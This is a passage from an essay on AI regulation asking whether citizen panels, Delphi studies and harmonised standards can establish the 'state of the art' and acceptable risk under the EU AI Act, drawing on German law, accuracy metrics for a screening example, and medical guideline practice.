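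Chance affects expert panels as well. If 75% of a profession supports a statement and two panels of 20 are drawn from it at random, the statement would reach a 75% threshold in only one of them nearly half the time. To check for this, an organiser who has recruited 40 experts for a Delphi study can divide them at random into two panels that never see each other's answers, and mark in the final report any statement that passed in only one.

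## Judging whether the outcome counts as accepted state of the art

The European Union's AI Act does not require manufacturers to follow citizens' juries, so a manufacturer could sell its screening system with setting A even if four juries in a row had preferred setting B. But the Act repeatedly refers to the state of the art, and a panel's answer would matter much more to manufacturers if it could count as part of that.

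### What the term means

When the European Commission asked standards organisations to write technical standards for the AI Act, it defined the state of the art as "a developed stage of technical capability at a given time", based on "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience" and "accepted as good practice in technology". It need not include the latest research if that is still experimental. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) quote the definition in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*.

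Most of this wording comes from ISO/IEC Guide 2, a vocabulary for standards work from two international standards organisations, but the words about good practice do not. Those words were also missing from the Commission's draft of December 2022. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, criticised that draft's definition as vague "to the point of being circular". They could not tell whether standards must match an existing state of the art or determine it themselves. Under the later wording, somebody has to accept a practice before it counts, but the definition does not specify whose acceptance matters.

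Guide 2 defines an acknowledged rule of technology as a technical provision that a majority of representative experts regard as reflecting the state of the art. A technical document is presumed to qualify if the groups with an interest in it worked on it together through consultation and consensus. Consensus means general agreement, not necessarily unanimity, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of those groups. The process must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

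Guide 2's definition of consensus differs from the percentage thresholds in Delphi studies. Suppose 15 of 20 experts support a limit on false alarms. If the five opponents come from different professions and have minor objections, the group may have reached consensus. If all five are family doctors, who would have to deal with the worried patients, and they keep objecting to the limit itself, the group has not reached consensus. The drawback of this definition is that people with no representative on the panel cannot sustain any opposition.

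### Three levels in German law

German law distinguishes three levels of technical practice. The Federal Constitutional Court explained the differences in 1978, in a case about a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar.

| Level | What the law demands | What a court has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | Methods that most practitioners accept and that have proved themselves in use | What practitioners mostly think |
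| State of the art (*Stand der Technik*) | More advanced methods that are technically available, even if few people use them yet | Which side is right when engineers disagree about what is necessary and feasible |
| State of science and technology | Every precaution that the latest science shows to be necessary, or no licence if engineers cannot yet provide it | What the latest science shows, including where scientists disagree |

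The lowest level is the easiest for a court to apply, but it lags behind technical progress. Nuclear power plants had to meet the highest level. The Commission's definition for AI matches none of the three exactly. Its reference to acceptance as good practice resembles the lowest level, while its exclusion of experimental research rules out the highest. A translator who writes *Stand der Technik* for "state of the art" may therefore suggest a stricter duty than the Commission intended.

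The judges in the Kalkar case also considered residual risk, the risk that remains after protective measures. They reasoned that a law demanding absolute safety would rule out almost any use of technology. Where a danger can be ruled out by the standard of practical reason, citizens have to bear the remaining uncertainty. But the court held that only parliament could make the basic decision for or against nuclear power. Scientists could report how likely an accident was, but parliament had to decide whether the country should accept that likelihood.

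### The AI Act and its missing standards

The AI Act refers to the "state of the art" in several places. Article 8 requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems and put them on the market ("providers") to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", which the Act's preamble also ties to the state of the art. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art.

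Harmonised standards are supposed to make such phrases usable. The procedure has four steps.

1. The Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for a standard on a particular requirement.
2. Their committees draft it, and national standards bodies comment and vote.
3. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
4. Authorities then presume that a system which conforms to the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. This is the presumption of conformity.

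Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it must demonstrate compliance without this advantage. Most companies will probably prefer the standard.

They can't do so yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. In October 2026 they published a standard on quality management for AI providers, while the others were still in development. Publication alone does not create the presumption, and the timeline does not record a citation of this standard in the Official Journal.

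The delay was one reason the EU amended the AI Act in 2026. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment and education now start on 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, which would probably include a medical screening system, start on 2 August 2028. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It instead refers developers to a Code of Practice, which does not give them a presumption of conformity.

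### Why acceptable risk fits badly

Article 9 of the AI Act requires a provider to reduce risks until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". The state of the art is a sensible guide to the technical work of finding ways to reduce risk, but judging the remaining risk is a different kind of task. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) compares AI with workplace safety, where researchers can measure the dose at which a chemical begins to harm people. Research can similarly show what causes an AI system to discriminate, but it cannot establish how much discrimination is tolerable.

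Orwat and colleagues also object to numerical limits on violations of fundamental rights. They argue that if a regulator accepts that a system will discriminate against a certain percentage of people, it treats those people as having less moral worth. This argument is persuasive for discrimination that a provider could avoid by not using AI, but less so for diagnostic errors. Human doctors make those errors too, and a regulator that accepted none would have to ban all screening.

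The Commission's first draft of Article 9 seemed to avoid the value question by requiring providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe how the Commission insisted on a strict reading of the same words for medical devices. In 2010 it objected to a risk management standard that let manufacturers weigh the cost of a precaution. A later version of the standard required them to reduce risks "without there being room for economic considerations". Device certifiers complained that they no longer knew where risk reduction should stop, and some consultants advised manufacturers to put their cost-benefit analysis in a separate document. In practice, certifiers came to accept state-of-the-art measures as evidence that a manufacturer had done everything possible, so how much risk was acceptable depended on what counted as good practice.

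In the screening example, moving from setting A to setting B reduces the risk of a missed illness but increases the risk of a needless biopsy, so choosing between them cannot reduce both risks "as far as possible". The final Act replaced that phrase with "as far as technically feasible", but both settings are feasible, so the new wording doesn't settle the choice either.

Good practice can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google's announcement in January 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted, to keep up with OpenAI. If the state of the art means what leading companies do, one company's product launch can lower it for everyone. Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer to ask whether a further precaution is reasonable. Under one version of this test, a company could omit a precaution only if the burden was grossly disproportionate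 to the risk. Companies would then have to give reasons, but someone would still have to decide what counts as grossly disproportionate.

Accuracy requirements involve the same kind of judgment. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) identify four choices behind any claim that a system is accurate enough: which measures to use, how to balance them, what data to test on, and what threshold to set. Their example is a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that never detected it could be about as accurate.

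The numbers from the screening example work the same way. Setting A is right about 94.9% of the 10,000 people and setting B about 85.0%, but a system that called nobody back would be right about 99%. Developers often use an F-score instead, which combines the share of ill people found with the share of call-backs that were justified:

F = (1 + β²) × found / ((1 + β²) × found + β² × missed + false alarms).

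A larger β gives more weight to missed illnesses. At β = 2, a common choice for this purpose, setting A scores 0.45 and setting B scores 0.24. B scores higher than A only when β exceeds about 12. A jury that accepted 200 false alarms for each additional case found would choose B, but a developer who thought β = 2 already favoured finding illness would choose A. Most jurors would have no way of noticing this conflict. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recommend reporting the separate figures and explaining the choice in words.

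The right pass mark may also depend on how the system is used. A system that replaces dermatologists should perhaps outperform them, whereas a less accurate one might be good enough to help family doctors decide whom to refer. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standard, official guideline or court ruling that defines an "appropriate" level of accuracy. They expect the planned standard on accuracy to specify how providers should choose, measure and document their figures, but to let providers set the level themselves. If so, a provider that followed the standard carefully might get the presumption of conformity whether it set the pass mark high or low.

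Gipiškis and colleagues, who write material for use in AI standards, accept that deciding whether a risk is acceptable takes moral as well as technical judgment. They argue that a company's safety engineers and managers should not decide this alone, but should investigate what society as a whole finds acceptable. In long-established industries, engineers can often look up a threshold that lawmakers have approved, but no such threshold is available for general-purpose AI. A citizen panel is one way to investigate what society finds acceptable.

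### Three pathways for standards bodies

*Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) sets out what standards bodies could do with such questions. The most direct option is to answer them, for example by requiring that a breast screening system raise no more than 200 false alarms for each additional cancer it finds. Manufacturers would then know exactly what to do, and patients everywhere would get the same protection.

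The usual objection is that standards bodies have no mandate for this. Orwat and colleagues point out that these bodies do not represent society, their procedures are often opaque, and courts and parliaments have little control over them. The Commission's request requires CEN and CENELEC to include expertise in fundamental rights. But most of the experts in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) thought that civil society groups faced prohibitive barriers, including the time required, the complexity of the work and the dominance of industry. The consensus rule in Guide 2 protects important interests only if their representatives are able to take part.

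EU institutions have recognised some of these problems. The Commission left ETSI, the third European standards organisation, out of its request for AI standards, which *The European Telecommunication Standards Institute (ETSI)* interprets as a signal that standards bodies need inclusive procedures. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, which people usually have to buy. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). More openness would let outsiders see the value judgments in a standard, but it would not give a committee the authority to make those judgments.

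Another objection would apply even to a perfectly representative committee. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* argues that a product cannot be certified as respecting fundamental rights in the way it can be certified as electrically safe, because a court has to assess whether the circumstances amount to a violation. Standards can still encourage good practice, such as testing a system on every ethnic group.

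On the second pathway, standards bodies avoid making their own value judgments and follow existing consensus, mainly in laws and treaties. Laux and colleagues found that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had generally done this. When ISO was preparing ISO 26000, a standard on social responsibility, its consumer policy committee wanted organisations to be able to get certified against it. A more diverse advisory group, which included trade unions, environmental groups and developing countries, recommended that the standard only give guidance. The group warned that ISO lacked the legitimacy to define social obligations, which it saw as a task for governments. ISO agreed, so organisations cannot be certified against ISO 26000.

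That decision was defensible, but the AI Act depends on standards that companies can certify against. Where no consensus exists, a committee that follows this pathway has to use vague language or describe a procedure. The manufacturer then has to answer the value question, although the CE mark on the product, which shows conformity with EU law, may give the impression that somebody has already answered it. Repeated citizen panels might supply some of the missing consensus. But standards bodies prefer documents that have more democratic authority than they do, and a citizen panel's report has little such authority unless a parliament or government adopts it.

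Laux and colleagues favour a third pathway, "ethical disclosure by default". A standard would specify the tests a provider must run and the results it must publish, and local decision-makers would choose the thresholds. For the screening system, the manufacturer would have to report missed illnesses and false alarms at each setting, separately for different groups of patients. A health service could give those figures to a citizens' jury before choosing between A and B.

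This approach allows for local differences. A region with too few radiologists to handle 1,500 false alarms has a reason to prefer A that its neighbour may not have. But Orwat and colleagues worry that buyers who receive information on residual risk may misunderstand or ignore it, and may face a lawsuit if a court later disagrees with their choice. They think Europe is missing an opportunity to define acceptable risk centrally, and want democratic processes to make the major decisions. The two positions are partly compatible. Parliament could prohibit any setting that misses far more illnesses in one ethnic group than in another, and let each health service decide how to balance missed illnesses against false alarms.

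### Four tests for a panel's answer

The definitions suggest four tests for whether a recommendation belongs to the state of the art.

- **Consolidated knowledge:** Do independent findings support it, or only one group's opinion?
- **Acceptance:** Do the people who would have to apply it accept it, without sustained opposition from an important group that it affects?
- **Proof in practice:** Has anyone used it under ordinary conditions and checked the results?
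- **Currency:** Does it fit today's technology, and is someone responsible for revising it?

The table applies them to typical examples.

| Test | One citizens' jury | Repeated citizen panels | Delphi guideline | Harmonised standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidated knowledge | No, it is one group's judgment of one briefing | Partly, as evidence of what informed citizens prefer | Yes, if a systematic review supports it | Usually for methods of testing, rarely for acceptable levels of risk |
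| Acceptance | By most of its members | Probably by much of the public, but not necessarily by professionals | By the professions on the panel, and by others if they adopt it | By the interests that took part in drafting it |
| Proof in practice | Not until a hospital tries the recommendation | Not until hospitals try it | Only if somebody studies its use | Not required before publication |
| Currency | On the day of the vote | Yes, if organisers repeat the panels | Until it goes out of date, unless someone updates it | Yes at first, but revision can be slow |

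A single jury fails most of the tests, however well it reasoned. Repeated panels do better on acceptance, especially if they heard different witnesses and still agreed. But they can establish only what informed citizens will accept, such as 200 false alarms to find one more case. A standards committee could cite the panels as good evidence of what the public accepts, without treating 200 as a technical fact.

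Expert guidelines can fall short too. The near-unanimous vote for FUTURE-AI, the guideline on medical AI, does not show that hospitals which follow it harm fewer patients. Even a harmonised standard can fail the practical test, because it can gain legal recognition before it is technically mature. The quality management standard published in October 2026 is too new for anyone to have years of experience with it. If the Commission cites it, providers will still get the presumption of conformity, because the presumption depends on citation and not on a record of success.

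Keeping a standard up to date is especially difficult for AI. A threshold based on last year's system may be too lenient for this year's. Orwat and colleagues add that new capabilities can upset an old balance between values. People who accepted ordinary security cameras, for example, had not agreed to software that infers emotions from faces. Orwat and colleagues want political procedures for regularly revisiting such decisions.

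Juries can make their answers last longer by stating a trade-off instead of choosing a product. A recommendation to use setting B becomes useless when the manufacturer replaces the system, but a recommendation to accept up to 200 more false alarms to find one more case can also guide the choice between two settings of the new system. The trade-off still needs review if a new treatment makes late diagnosis less dangerous or a blood test replaces the biopsy.

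### How German medical guidelines gain standing

Doctors have long had to turn uncertain evidence and value judgments into recommendations that colleagues will follow. In Germany, the Association of the Scientific Medical Societies (AWMF) classifies guidelines by how they were developed.

| Class | Representative group and formal consensus procedure | Systematic review of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
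| S1 | No | No |
| S2k | Yes | No |
| S2e | No | Yes |
| S3 | Yes | Yes |

A representative group in this sense should include the medical societies whose members will use the guideline, other professions involved in the treatment, and patients. It is not a random sample. Members declare their interests, and those with a significant conflict must abstain from the relevant votes. A neutral moderator leads the discussion, which may use a Delphi study or a structured meeting.

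The guideline reports the strength of agreement on each recommendation. More than 95% is strong consensus, more than 75% is consensus, and more than 50% is majority approval. Support from 15 of 20 members, exactly 75%, would therefore count only as majority approval. The guideline separately indicates how firmly doctors should follow each recommendation by using "shall", "should" or "may". A group can agree unanimously that doctors "may" offer a test if everyone thinks the benefits and harms are closely balanced. Reporting both measures lets readers distinguish a united but cautious panel from a divided one.

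These guidelines influence legal judgments without being law. The German Civil Code generally requires doctors to meet the professional standards accepted at the time of treatment. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that judges must not simply equate a guideline with those standards. A guideline may describe the standard correctly in a particular case, but it does not replace the opinion of an expert witness. Even a carefully prepared panel judgment is therefore only evidence of accepted practice, and a court can still find that practice has changed.

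An AI guideline could copy the classes, the graded votes and the rules on conflicts of interest, but it would be harder to reproduce a profession that accepts the result. Doctors share an aim, owe duties to their patients and belong to the societies that write the guidelines. Laux and colleagues observe that AI development has no comparable common aims or duties, no long professional history, and few proven methods for putting ethical principles into practice. A guideline on honest chatbots would have no obvious professional membership to adopt it.

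AI in medicine is an easier case because the profession already exists. Radiologists, family doctors and patients could write an S3 guideline on choosing a setting for AI screening. They could first commission several citizens' juries and treat the results as evidence of how the public weighs missed illnesses against false alarms. If the guideline group recommended one setting after the juries had preferred another, it would have to explain why. The juries' judgment would reach hospitals through a kind of document doctors already recognise, and hospitals could report whether the recommended setting worked as expected.

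### Whether the method could qualify instead

A method for running panels might become state of the art even if no panel's verdict does. The Commission's definition covers processes as well as products, and standards bodies already write standards for procedures such as quality management. Similarly, the randomised trial is an accepted way to test a drug, although the result of any one trial may be wrong.

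Some parts of the method come close to passing the four tests. Lotteries with quotas have a mathematical theory behind them, and organisers have used them in many countries. In 2020 the OECD published good practice principles that cover representativeness, balanced information, time for discussion and a public response from the authority. Experiments support the use of facilitators and rules to limit polarisation. Other parts are still experimental. Researchers have rarely tested how far a different set of witnesses would change a jury's answer, and AI mediators are developing too quickly for anyone to have settled on good practice. Hundreds of completed panels show that organisers can run them, but it is much harder to show that decisions turn out better afterwards.

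The AI Act leaves a little room for such a method. Article 9 requires that someone judge the residual risk acceptable but does not specify who. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted Article 9 to mention involving experts and external stakeholders "when relevant". The negotiators moved that idea to the preamble, under which providers should also document and explain their choices. A future standard could require a provider to record whom it consulted about acceptable risk and how. A well-run jury would be good evidence of consultation, but a much weaker exercise could also meet that requirement.

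However, there are good reasons not to standardise panels. Orwat and colleagues warn that when standards govern procedures instead of results, companies may concentrate on complying and stop asking what their systems do to people. A company could convene 40 citizens, meet every requirement and advertise its jury as certified, even if it asked them only how they would like to use its product. ISO refused to allow certification against ISO 26000, possibly because it feared companies would use the certificate as a facade.

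Standardisation could also set the rules for a young method too early. Organisers are still learning how to replace drop-outs, give affected minorities a proper hearing and combine local panels, partly by trying different approaches. A detailed standard would favour large consultancies that can handle the paperwork over a community group that wants to hold a neighbourhood jury. And if standards committees lack the legitimacy to decide how much risk the public should bear, they may also lack the legitimacy to decide how the public should deliberate about it.

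A reporting standard would avoid much of this. Laux and colleagues propose a similar rule for providers, who would have to disclose test results but not meet a prescribed threshold. Organisers could choose any format, but would have to publish who wrote the question, which options they ruled out before the panel met, how many people declined the invitation, which witnesses they rejected, how members voted and what the sponsor did with the answer. The Brussels jury on sharing electricity might have passed a checklist of good methods, but readers of a required list of excluded options would have learned that the jurors were not supposed to ask whether anyone should use AI at all.
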